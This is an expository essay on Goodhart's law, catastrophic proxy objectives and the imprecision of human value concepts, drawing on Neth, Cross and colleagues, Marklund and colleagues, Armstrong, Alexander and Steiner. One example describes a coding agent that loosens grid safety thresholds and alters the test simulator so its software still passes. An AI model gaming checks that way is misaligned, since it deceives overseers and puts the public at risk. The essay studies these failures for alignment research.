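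Under Compactness, optimisation can do unlimited damage. For any utility level *u*, however low, some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, the system can beat that score by reducing the feature further and using the freed resources to raise the proxy. Every state with a proxy score higher than that has a true utility below *u*, and an unlimited optimiser ends up among them. Conversely, without Compactness, there is always some incomplete proxy, and some way of optimising it, for which utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

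Neth's example of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, shows why the condition "if an omitted feature can fall far enough" is important. The constraint is still 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and somebody optimises happiness alone. The first two rows below are his cases, and the other two apply the same formula with a lower minimum for beauty.

| Starting happiness and beauty | Lowest possible beauty | Value at the start | Value after optimising happiness |
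|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | −1 | 4 | 3.29 |
| 2 and 2 | −10 | 4 | −5.68 |

Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, so giving up more and more beauty adds almost no happiness. Compactness holds in every row, yet someone who starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty gains from optimising the proxy if beauty can't fall below zero. Neth concludes that Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. Under Compactness, things would go badly if the minimum were low enough, but the actual minimum may be higher.

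Neth also thinks Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. With such a function, if *u* is low enough, every state within the budget has a utility of at least *u*. The set of these states is unbounded, because a feature can always fall further without breaking the budget. Neth's example is the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps every total to a value between 0 and 1 and keeps all states in the same order. Optimising happiness from a starting point of 3 and 3 still makes the world worse by this measure, but Compactness fails.

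Neth suggests two conditions of his own. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then never leads to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes the world worse than it is now.

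With a minimum of zero for beauty, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state has about 3.32 of each good. Actual Balance holds only for someone who starts with 3 of each. That person loses 1.75 by optimising happiness, while someone who starts with 2 of each gains 0.25. Both end up about 2.4 below the best state. Neth suggests comparing this shortfall with the value lost in discovering and optimising what really matters. If that loss is more than 2.4, the crude proxy is the better choice.

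Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which may have gaps, so people who doubt that values are precise enough to assign a number to every state can still accept the argument. But they need a settled judgement that any world with the omitted feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. That judgement is easy to accept if the feature is freedom from torture, but harder if the feature is privacy and the world with minimal privacy is much happier, because people may have no settled view about that trade-off.

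Neth's results apply only to the long run. Without further assumptions about how the system moves through possible states, they don't establish whether the decline comes after a week or a thousand years.

### A flaw that almost no test would find

A value function can also include everything people care about and still be badly wrong about a few states. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who compare an agent's value function *g* with the human value function *f* and release the agent if the two agree closely enough. Could a catastrophic *g* pass this test?

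Cross and colleagues describe optimisation as a shift in probabilities. An agent with no power leaves the probability of each state unchanged. As its power *k* grows, probability moves towards the states with the highest *g*. In Gans's example, the agent multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k·g) and rescales. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic only if unlimited power drives *f* to its lowest level. This must hold for every method of optimisation that fits their definition and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance.

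Their simplest world has a finite number of states. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching, and the trains will crash if both turn:

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes but would still cause the crash. If people regard no state as perfect, a single error can always make an agent aim for a catastrophe. A test rules out every catastrophic value function only if it requires perfect agreement. With 20 switches, an agent could be wrong about just one of more than a million settings and still aim for that one.

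Catastrophe is less likely if people regard many states as perfect. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and people give 250 of them the top value of 1 and make some distinctions among the rest. A catastrophic value function must underrate all 250 and overrate one of the worst states, so it needs at least 251 errors. If *g*'s only error were to give one terrible state the top value, 251 states would share first place. An agent that chose among them with equal probability would pick the terrible one only 0.4 per cent of the time.

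Cross and colleagues then turn to a continuous world, whose states are points in a box and whose value functions have no sudden jumps. They test the agent at randomly chosen states, allow differences up to some tolerance, and require that larger differences be rare. For every human value function *f*, and any tolerance and permitted error rate above zero, some catastrophic function passes. One such function is *f* with a very thin spike added, which reaches 1 at the state people like least, and with the other peaks lowered slightly, within the tolerance, so that no other state scores as high. If the spike covers a millionth of the states, a test on 1,000 random ones will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, but unlimited optimisation will find it.

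These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the function with the spike as not particularly natural and expect that a strict test would leave most natural proxies well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, so they consider assuming that simpler value functions are more probable. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and they have no argument for choosing a particular language. They still see enough danger to recommend research into designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions.

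Showing that a slightly wrong value function with catastrophic results exists is far from showing that a learning algorithm is likely to produce it. There is no obvious reason for a learning algorithm to put a spike in value at exactly the worst state. It might put one somewhere by accident, as with the odd text fragments that some reward models overrate. Unlimited optimisation would then lead to the state with the spike, which could be mediocre or terrible.

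### The right features at the wrong exchange rate

In their third setting, Cross and colleagues assume that researchers can guarantee much more about the agent. It cares about every feature people care about and always prefers more of each. It can be wrong only about how much of one feature is worth giving up for another.

Suppose a restaurant agent cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are, and has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can make a few excellent meals or many poor ones. Its best choice will lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options from which no feature can increase unless another decreases. At one end of this frontier, the number of meals is as high as possible and there is no customer satisfaction. Some value function that always prefers more meals and more satisfaction is highest at that point. Cross and colleagues prove that,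 if the feasible set is bounded, optimising a proxy of this kind can reduce human value to a given level or below if and only if human value is that low somewhere on the frontier.

Neth's constraint illustrates how far off the exchange rate must be to do serious damage. People value happiness and beauty equally, and the best total is 6.64. An agent that counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty still reaches 6.47. With a weight of ten it reaches 5.05, and beauty disappears altogether only at a weight of 19. Modest errors have modest effects here because each further unit of happiness uses twice as many resources as the one before. If every unit used the same amount, even a small error in the weights could lead an agent that simply adds up weighted features to produce only one of them.

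A completely catastrophic result is harder to get in this setting, because the point the agent chooses on the frontier would also have to be the worst feasible state. Usually something worse is feasible. For example, a restaurant that serves many bad meals could instead throw some of them away. An agent that cares about all the right things has no reason to waste any of them. Cross and colleagues can draw a feasible region where the agent's choice is the worst state, but they don't think it is a natural one.

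### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much more a designer might need to tell the agent about human preferences to avoid these errors. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and maximises the objective.

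One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could rule out both tricks once it knew about them, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

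Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. This is a milder definition than Cross and colleagues use, since the outcome needn't be the worst possible.

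To see where the information requirement comes from, suppose that all possible outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and that the agent will be able to bring about only the outcomes in one group. The designer doesn't know which group that will be. The proxy's favourite outcome must therefore be safe in a large share of the groups. If nothing about one outcome reveals anything about another, the designer has to supply information for each group separately. In general, the number of bits that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences is at least

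(1/*p*) × D(*t*, ε)

where *p* is the agent's average chance of bringing about any one outcome on purpose, taking the outcome for which this is highest. The threshold is *t*, and ε is slightly above the expected value of optimising a random objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a yes-or-no event of probability *t* and one of probability ε:

D(*t*, ε) = *t* log₂(*t*/ε) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − ε))

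If *t* is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two responses conveys at most one bit about their preferences, so a designer who relied only on such choices would need at least 4 million of them, far more than the 300,000 in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and the text that language models learn from contains a great deal of information about what people want.

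Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. A complete outcome for the coding agent includes every future prompt, log and piece of data, which they estimate might take terabytes to specify. Since any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, the designer might need to cover millions or billions of them. This reasoning seems hasty, because in their own analysis D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and not directly on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, however long its full description.

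Safe outcomes may well be much rarer than that, because most conceivable histories are meaningless noise. People can exclude the noise with a short rule, but the theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it treats each outcome's value as independent of the others. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories and all outcomes in a category have the same value. They argue that categories won't help much if the outcomes within each one are attainable in the same circumstances, since *p* then stays as small as before.

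That argument works for narrow categories. A broad one, such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now", might be attainable almost every time. Then *p* would be close to 1, and the theorem would require very little information. How hard it is to specify a safe proxy therefore depends on whether people's values divide outcomes into broad groups that are clearly good or bad. They often do in familiar circumstances, but a very capable agent may create circumstances where they don't.

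The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. They consider an agent that starts with the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The agent can move away from these policies to get more proxy reward, but is penalised for drifting too far. For any information budget above zero, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation with which the agent does better on average than if it had kept to its starting policies. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are, so that choosing among them can help.

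Mild optimisation also helped in Gans's example. But Goldilocks' law only guarantees that a good optimisation strength exists, and doesn't give a designer a way to find it.

### How much optimisation, and of what?

Many of these results concern what happens in the limit, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give the name Extinction-level Goodhart's Law to the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. A related blog post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, separates two versions of the claim, which differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is":

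- Weak version: for virtually every goal, there is an amount of optimisation power that leads to extinction.
- Uniform version: there is an amount of optimisation power that leads to extinction for virtually every goal.

Suppose a thin spike scores 1 and covers a millionth of the possible states, while all the others score 0.95. An agent that starts with equal probabilities and multiplies them by e^(k·g) is more likely to end up in the spike than outside it only once *k* exceeds about 276. If the spike covers a trillionth of the states, *k* has to be twice as large. Every spike is dangerous if this kind of agent is powerful enough, but the power required keeps growing as spikes get thinner, so no single level is dangerous for all of them. An agent that jumped straight to the highest-scoring state would find any spike at once.

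The weak version could be true in a world where AI never endangers anyone, because the dangerous amounts of power might be out of reach. People who disagree about AI risk could accept it and still disagree about the quantities. For a particular proxy, it is more useful to know when further optimisation starts to do harm, and when the result becomes worse than no optimisation. Gans's table shows both points, but nobody has comparable figures for a real AI system and human values as a whole.

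Value fragility is the broader idea that a world intensely optimised for one set of values will be almost worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. The best-known illustration, an AI that values only paperclips and turns everything into them, can mislead because its values are very different from human ones. Even mild optimisation for paperclips would produce little that people want.

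A closer case is an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly skewed idea of each. For example, it might count a comforting half-truth as honest. On most requests it will behave almost exactly like a system with the right ideas. It will behave disastrously only if it finds or creates situations where a small difference in concepts makes an enormous difference to what it should do. It is unclear how much optimisation that takes. The GPT-4o update shows that ordinary training can bring out a skewed idea of helpfulness, but the harm was noticeable and OpenAI could withdraw the model.

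Values also differ in how much it takes to satisfy them. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can make one and leave the rest of the world alone, but an agent that wants as many as possible can't. Values that many different worlds fully satisfy are called satiable. They are less fragile because, as in Cross and colleagues' finite world, a proxy has to be wrong about many states before it excludes all the good ones. Someone who only wants to prevent suffering, for example, could accept a world of paperclips or bare rock. An agent might also care somewhat about what other people want, and if their wants are modest, it could satisfy them with even a small share of its attention.

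Satiable values offer less protection if the agent also has values that take far more resources to satisfy. An agent might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a small amount of resources and still want the rest of the universe for the last 1 per cent. What happens to most of the world would then depend on its most demanding values. People could still do well if the agent's other values led it to reserve something for them, but they couldn't count on the agent being content with what it had.

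In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws may be a problem in a system that has long-term goals about outcomes and optimises for them extremely hard. But he argues that developers don't need to build systems like that. He is therefore less worried, especially about systems with intermediate capabilities, than Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a recent book that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

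Carlsmith's argument removes the need for a perfect value function, provided that developers can control what kind of motivation their systems develop. Marklund and colleagues explain that developers may still want to reward outcomes, because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, and much of the promise of superintelligence lies in such tasks. It is still an open question whether training on such rewards produces agents that pursue outcomes as single-mindedly as the theorems assume. Marklund and colleagues note that many systems stop learning before release and no longer explicitly optimise anything, and they leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

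## Why words for values give unclear verdicts in extreme cases

The theorems about catastrophic proxies compare an agent's values with a human value function that assigns a number to every state of the world. People may not have such a function. For example, someone with firm views on theft and famine may have no view about a world of imperfectly copied minds. An unclear answer can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

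### Four causes of an unclear answer

Suppose a hospital has one kidney available, and a member of its transplant committee can't say which of two patients should get it. She may not know her own values yet. Perhaps she has never considered whether years of waiting should count, but would reach a firm view if she thought about it. Or she may know her values but report them wrongly, because she is tired and ticks the wrong box. Her values may also contradict each other. She may believe both that the sickest patient should come first and that the kidney should go to whoever will live longest with it, when the sickest patient is not the one who will live longest.

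Finally, she may be relying on a concept that doesn't settle the case. Suppose one patient is in a coma, and an imperfect digital copy of his mind asks the hospital to give the kidney to the other patient. She could know every fact about the copy, and be certain that patients may refuse treatment, and still be unable to say whether he has refused the kidney.

| Cause | Is there a settled answer? | Effect of asking her more questions |
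|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know her values | Yes, but she hasn't found it | She may find it |
| Her reports are noisy | Yes | Unbiased errors average out |
| Her values contradict each other | Each value gives one, but they clash | The clash becomes clearer |
| The concept is imprecise | No | Her answers may depend on how the questioner puts the case |

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to distinguish imprecision from ignorance. He imagines someone who has never thought about population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. A simulation introduces this person to the subject in a hundred different reasonable ways and asks for his opinion at the end of each. In 45 of them he favours the highest total welfare, in 15 the highest average, and in 40 a compromise. We then know everything about what he would say, but somebody still has to decide what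 to count as his view. They could adopt the most common answer, weight the three by frequency, or weight them equally. Armstrong calls this fuzziness, and argues that more information would remove uncertainty but not fuzziness.

The split alone doesn't prove imprecision. If the hundred simulated people all came to agree after another year of thought, their early answers would look more like noise around a settled view. Armstrong's numbers don't show whether further thought would narrow the spread.

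*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) instead separates the epistemic problem of finding out what people want from the normative problem of deciding what an AI system should aim at. Ignorance and noise belong to the epistemic problem, while contradiction and imprecision belong to the normative one because they require someone to make a decision. The paper adds a dynamic problem, which arises when the target changes over time, so even a clear answer may go out of date.

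Agreement in clear cases can hide these problems. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on allocation problems and found that the models could look well aligned in unambiguous cases but diverge sharply from people in contested ones. Most contested allocations probably involve conflicting values more than imprecise concepts. But the study also examined indecision, which the usual way of training a reward model discards, because raters must pick the better of two responses and can't record that neither seemed better.

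### When the components of a concept come apart

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains how people can use a word confidently for years without settling what it means. It starts from a fact about correlated traits. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. If the two traits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, people whose arm strength is four standard deviations above average typically have grip strength only 3.6 standard deviations above average, so someone with a slightly weaker arm can easily beat them on grip.

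Alexander thinks that "happiness" is a bundle of several traits. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come top. Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives, and Australia has low rates of depression. The word still has meaning, since nobody doubts that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

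He suggests that children learn it from examples like these two. Suppose life satisfaction and positive emotion both run from 0 to 10. The millionaire scores 9 on each, and the prisoner scores 1 on each. Finland scores 8 for satisfaction and 5 for emotion, and Costa Rica has the reverse. One child forms a concept in which satisfaction counts twice as much as emotion, and another child does the opposite. Both children put the millionaire at 9 and the prisoner at 1. But the first child puts Finland at 7 and Costa Rica at 6, the second reverses these scores, and the examples they learned from don't show either child to be wrong.

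If one life is better than another in every component, any positive weights rank it higher. The choice of weights matters only when each life is better in some component. Strong optimisation makes such comparisons the normal case, because it pushes towards the Pareto frontier, where any gain in one component requires a loss in another. So the examples from which people learned a value word are least useful for the choices a powerful optimiser would face.

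Alexander makes the same argument about morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. He then doubts his metaphor of arm and grip strength, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip. A universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria might be ideal for some utilitarians, but a religious believer would find it abominable rather than second best. He instead compares moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland. Past that point, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map.

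Moral systems can also conflict within one person in extreme cases. Alexander's moral sense follows all the competing systems at once, so he finds the extreme conclusion of each one repugnant. He thinks utilitarianism works well enough while creating and destroying people is hard. Once it becomes easy, one version favours creating as many people as possible and another favours creating none, and he dislikes both.

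One commenter asked why he would feel disgust if he had no definite moral system behind the feeling. Another answered that immediate reactions can be strong even when reflection yields no judgement. That seems right, and rejecting each of two outcomes doesn't rank one above the other. It is harder to say whether Alexander's values contradict each other in these cases or his idea of goodness is imprecise. The answer depends on whether he values total welfare and the other things separately or only ever had one undivided idea of goodness.

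Alexander says the problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can say that one moral theory is correct and the rest are mistaken. Their problem is instead ignorance, because the ordinary cases where the theories agree won't help them find out which one is correct.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* denies that components such as positive emotion and meaning agree even in ordinary lives. It argues that the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle, so people gain meaning by giving up positive emotion. Its evidence is anecdotal. One example is a chief executive who describes crushing stress but also says the work gives him enormous energy, and another is a veteran who loved the Vietnam War and felt he could tell nobody. The reply also mentions lives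 that are both enjoyable and full of meaning. It ends unsure whether the correlation between the two is positive, negative or absent, and objects that people pick the examples that suit their story.

This objection is fair against Alexander too, since he assumes a positive correlation without measuring it. His own survey results don't obviously support him, because a country's average mostly describes ordinary lives, and the rankings already differ. But if the objection is right about meaning and emotion, people have more reason to worry about the word "happiness". They would often have to choose between its components in ordinary life, and an AI system could run into disputed cases well before any extreme. The objection undermines the idea of a safe middle region, but not the claim that the word covers different things.

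A commenter on Alexander's essay raises a deeper worry, using an example from Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment. A robot represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, and its goal is to have fewer blue ones. The real world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so it's unclear what that goal means there. If there is likewise no such thing as a total amount of happiness, choosing better weights won't fix the concept, because there is nothing to add up.

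### The web of connotations

Armstrong describes concepts as webs of connotations, in which each idea is tied to others that accompany it in ordinary experience. "Slave", for instance, is tied to force, suffering and the wish to escape. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he argues that these ideas no longer go together in situations far enough from ordinary life. His main example is a race of willing slaves, the Ood in *Doctor Who*, whom one character describes as born for slavery. Douglas Adams invented a similar case, an animal that wants people to eat it and recommends its own liver.

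Some verdicts remain clear. Armstrong sees no point in freeing slaves who are willing, and no advantage in eating an animal that objects instead of one that doesn't. People who imagine the willing slaves also remain sure that they don't want to be slaves themselves. Armstrong finds it much harder to say whether anyone should change the slaves' desires so that they want freedom, and whether using force rather than subtle manipulation would make a difference.

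Armstrong also separates how to treat such beings from whether to create them. Unconscious robots seem better to him than conscious willing slaves, and meat grown in a vat better than willing livestock. He therefore proposes that an AI system should avoid such situations by default. One commenter tested this by asking whether outsiders should change the inhabitants of a happy world that already existed, where nobody could conceive of liberty. Armstrong answered that one can decline to change them and still prefer that they had never existed.

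Another commenter compared the slaves with an ordinary person whom a wizard brainwashes into servitude. Most people would want to restore the victim's old desires. Armstrong replied that restoring the victim would partly satisfy his earlier wishes about his own future, while a being created to serve had no earlier wishes to satisfy. The commenter pointed out that people also have wishes about their descendants and about other sentient beings, and asked why those should count for less. In ordinary life, the word "willing" indicates that someone considered the alternatives and that nobody tampered with their judgement, but in these cases one can be true without the other.

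A record of people's choices would not resolve this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. For example, suppose a data set contains a million choices from ordinary life between freedom and slavery, and people always chose freedom. The data would be consistent with an objection to force, to suffering, or to servitude itself, and these objections lead to different verdicts on the willing slaves.

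The connotations in a web can also stop going together without doing harm. Armstrong mentions sexuality, where this has already happened to the old web, and he thinks people may well accept the new situation on reflection. Other considerations can therefore outweigh his default.

People can also be unsure how to apply words that have nothing to do with value. Friedrich Waismann argued that doubt can arise even about words with good rules, because nobody can foresee every circumstance in which they might have to apply them. He named this "open texture". Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists some of his cases, including a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold. Philosophers of language distinguish open texture from vagueness, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates with a man 180 centimetres tall. Whether he counts as tall has no absolute answer,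 and people give competing verdicts. A rule could remove the doubt by setting the line at 181 centimetres. According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, which is the permanent possibility that a word will turn out to be vague in some new case.

Waismann's claim is about empirical words, but it seems at least as plausible for "consent" or "slavery". If it is right, developers can't deal with imprecision by writing a longer definition in advance. They can repair the definition when a strange case comes up, but the repaired version will have gaps too.

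Morally underdefined situations fall into such gaps. When a commenter objected that any state of the universe is perfectly definite, Armstrong agreed and said that people's moral intuitions are the underdefined part. His favourite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had decided whether a president could use force to prevent it. Lincoln's predecessor concluded that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it, while Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. Both positions had some support in precedent. Since the question had no settled answer, whichever reading prevailed would partly create one.

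The stakes can be very high. Armstrong cites the "repugnant conclusion", drawn by some views of population ethics, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller and much happier one. It would be terrible to create such a world and only then notice a good argument against it. He also asks whether people would accept a slightly higher risk of human extinction to avoid morally doubtful worlds like that one. Any action an AI system takes in such circumstances will in effect answer the question for them.

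### Divergence without an exact target

If values are imprecise, it is unclear what a proxy for them diverges from. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, argues in *Goodhart* that researchers should stop looking for one true set of values, because people are physical systems and extracting preferences from them requires choices about how to model them. For example, an observer could model a reluctant addict as wanting heroin, or as not wanting it but suffering from a compulsion. Both models can fit every fact about his brain and behaviour. Steiner thinks both may be acceptable, so the observer shouldn't treat them as rival guesses about a single hidden truth.

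He calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart. It treats human values as a tiny target and any miss as a disaster, so attempts to teach values to an AI system look hopeless. His alternative, Relative Goodhart, compares sets of inferred values only with one another. On this view, optimisation goes wrong when it makes the world extremely good by one reasonable interpretation of what people want and bad by others.

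Suppose a world can hold at most 12 points of satisfaction and emotion combined, and starts with 4 of each. An agent optimises the first child's concept of happiness, which gives satisfaction two thirds of the weight. It might begin by raising both components to 6, and both children would then say that happiness had risen from 4 to 6. After that, it can raise its score only by trading emotion for satisfaction. When the world has 12 points of satisfaction and none of emotion, the first child rates it at 8, but the second child's rating has fallen back to 4. This is the familiar rise and fall from optimising a proxy, and it doesn't require either child to have the true concept.

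Steiner grants that the usual picture works well on easy problems. Most examples of Goodhart's law involve people who were wrong about what optimising a proxy would do. The officials who paid for dead cobras didn't want more cobras on any interpretation of their wishes. Steiner disagrees with the usual picture about extreme cases, where interpretations of human values start to conflict. He thinks the whole idea of people having preferences breaks down there, and he denies that a sufficiently precise account of human values would find a wonderful world among those cases.

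One reader objected that Steiner's argument shows only that values are hard to infer, not that true values don't exist. The objection is reasonable because several models can fit the evidence even if only one is correct. The reader added that assuming exact values exist is the most favourable assumption for anyone trying to specify them. If proxies fail even then, they will hardly do better when there are no exact values. The theorems about catastrophic proxies therefore still matter if Steiner is right, but safety would then no longer mean matching one correct function.

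One difficulty with relative Goodhart is that somebody must decide which interpretations are reasonable. If every model of a person counted, any action would be objectionable under some model. Steiner proposes that an AI system should learn how people want it to model them. He admits that this is circular but thinks the circularity is acceptable. It may be, but the process will have different starting points for two people who want different models.

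Another reader pointed out that avoiding strange situations may not be possible. The future will differ from the past, particularly if people want AI systems to invent new technologies, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. Steiner accepts that avoiding large effects is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to make big changes to the world.

### The reverse Goodhart problem

So far, the worry has been that optimising a proxy will leave people worse off. Armstrong asks in *The reverse Goodhart problem* why anyone should expect that direction. Let *U* be the proxy and *V* what people value. Maximising *U* can't do better for *V* than maximising *V* directly, which is true by definition. It is a further claim that *V* will start to fall when someone pushes *U* hard enough, and Armstrong shows that this isn't true of every pair. For any *V* that suffers in this way, there is another function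 that does the opposite:

*V′* = 2*U* − *V*

Wherever the proxy overestimates *V* by some amount, it underestimates *V′* by the same amount. Some invented figures illustrate this:

| Proxy *U* | Original values *V* | Alternative values *V′* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 20 | 12 | 28 |
| 25 | 6 | 44 |

An observer who had seen only the first row couldn't tell *V* from *V′*. If people valued *V′*, optimising the proxy would turn out far better than they expected. Armstrong concludes that anyone who predicts a bad outcome must know something about human values beyond their past agreement with the proxy.

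Several readers thought Armstrong was cheating. They argued that people choose a proxy because they can't measure their goal, whereas *V′* already contains the proxy. One reader compared him to a marksman who shoots first and then draws the bullseye around the hole. Armstrong replied that the relation is symmetrical, because *V* equals 2*U* − *V′*, so if *U* is easy to define, *V* and *V′* are about equally hard to define. His critics answered that "human flourishing" is a simpler idea than "twice GDP minus human flourishing".

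One reader's proposed fix was not to expect two quantities that have moved together in familiar conditions to do so in extreme ones without a good reason. There is no such reason for GDP and human flourishing, but there is one for GDP and *V′*, because GDP is part of the formula for *V′*. An object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons will also keep moving together under very strong optimisation, at least until a black hole forms. Armstrong found these classifications useful.

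He also gave more natural examples, in which the proxy is a cautious version of the goal. Someone might care about average welfare but use the welfare of the worst-off person as the proxy. If the worst-off person's welfare rises without limit, the average must too. A less interesting example is a proxy that is the logarithm of the goal. The goal grows faster than the proxy, but an agent that maximises either will choose the same actions unless outcomes are uncertain.

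The original *V′* has a flaw that shows even in ordinary cases. Real proxies never match values perfectly, so some pairs of countries will have the same GDP but flourish to different degrees. Because *V′* subtracts flourishing, it ranks the less flourishing country higher, which hardly anyone would accept. Armstrong's general point still holds, because ruling out *V′* took a judgement about values, and a measured correlation would not have been enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on the same kind of judgement when they assumed that people want more of every feature and that the features compete for resources.

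### Thought experiments as evidence about values

Comparing two countries with the same GDP is a small thought experiment. It holds one factor fixed and changes another, which separates two theories that agree on most real cases. Philosophers often invent much stranger examples for this purpose. In one by Judith Thomson, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Doctors seldom have to kill anyone to save as many people as they can, so ordinary medicine gives little sign of whether someone really thinks morality requires saving the greatest number. Most people decide that the surgeon must not kill the visitor, and so discover that they don't hold this view.

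Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, defend this use of invented cases. They work within wide reflective equilibrium, a method in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less credible. A case helps if most of its audience can reach a definite judgement about it, they still hold that judgement after some reflection, and the judgement conflicts with the belief at issue. They argue that a case's strangeness has little bearing on whether it meets these conditions.

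Stoner and Swartwood use a seven-legged alien to show that a bizarre case can be clear. The alien, which has a snout, lands on Earth and asks the way to the library. Killing and eating it to see how it tastes would plainly be wrong, so human DNA can't be the only thing that gives a creature moral standing. Derek Parfit's earthquake case is less bizarre, but they can't say what the right verdict is. You and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage. You could save your child by using an unwilling stranger's body as a shield, but she would lose a leg. You could also save yourself, but she would lose her other leg. You think only saving a child's life could justify such an injury, so you save your child and let yourself die. Stoner and Swartwood can't tell whether this is wrong because the example is too intricate and omits details such as why the stranger refuses.

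A judgement that seems clear at first may also become less clear on reflection. Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, although he minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Most readers immediately call him irrational. But Stoner and Swartwood, following the philosopher Sharon Street, point out that his life is hard to imagine. He schedules all his suffering for Tuesdays, then hates the result when they arrive. Perhaps he is irrational, or perhaps callous towards a part of himself that he no longer recognises. A questioner who recorded only the first reaction would miss this uncertainty.

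Isolating a factor has limits too. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who finds his cousin drowning and watches. They seem equally bad, which suggests that killing is no worse than letting die. Philippa Foot's rescue case suggests the opposite. A rescue worker hurrying to save five people may drive past one person who needs her help, but it is worse if she runs him over because he is blocking the road. Shelly Kagan's explanation is that a factor can matter in one case and not in another. This is a problem for value functions built from fixed weights, because a weight inferred from an isolated case may not hold in others.

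Critics also think that strange cases mislead people about the real world. Henry Shue objects to the ticking bomb story, in which torturing one prisoner will certainly save thousands of lives, because it adds a certainty that real interrogators never have and leaves out the ways that real torture goes wrong. Stoner and Swartwood reply that the story is still a fair test of the belief that torture is wrong in every conceivable case, and that using it to plan real interrogations is a misuse. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) similarly argues that a case should be judged more by the argument it is used in than by whether it could happen.

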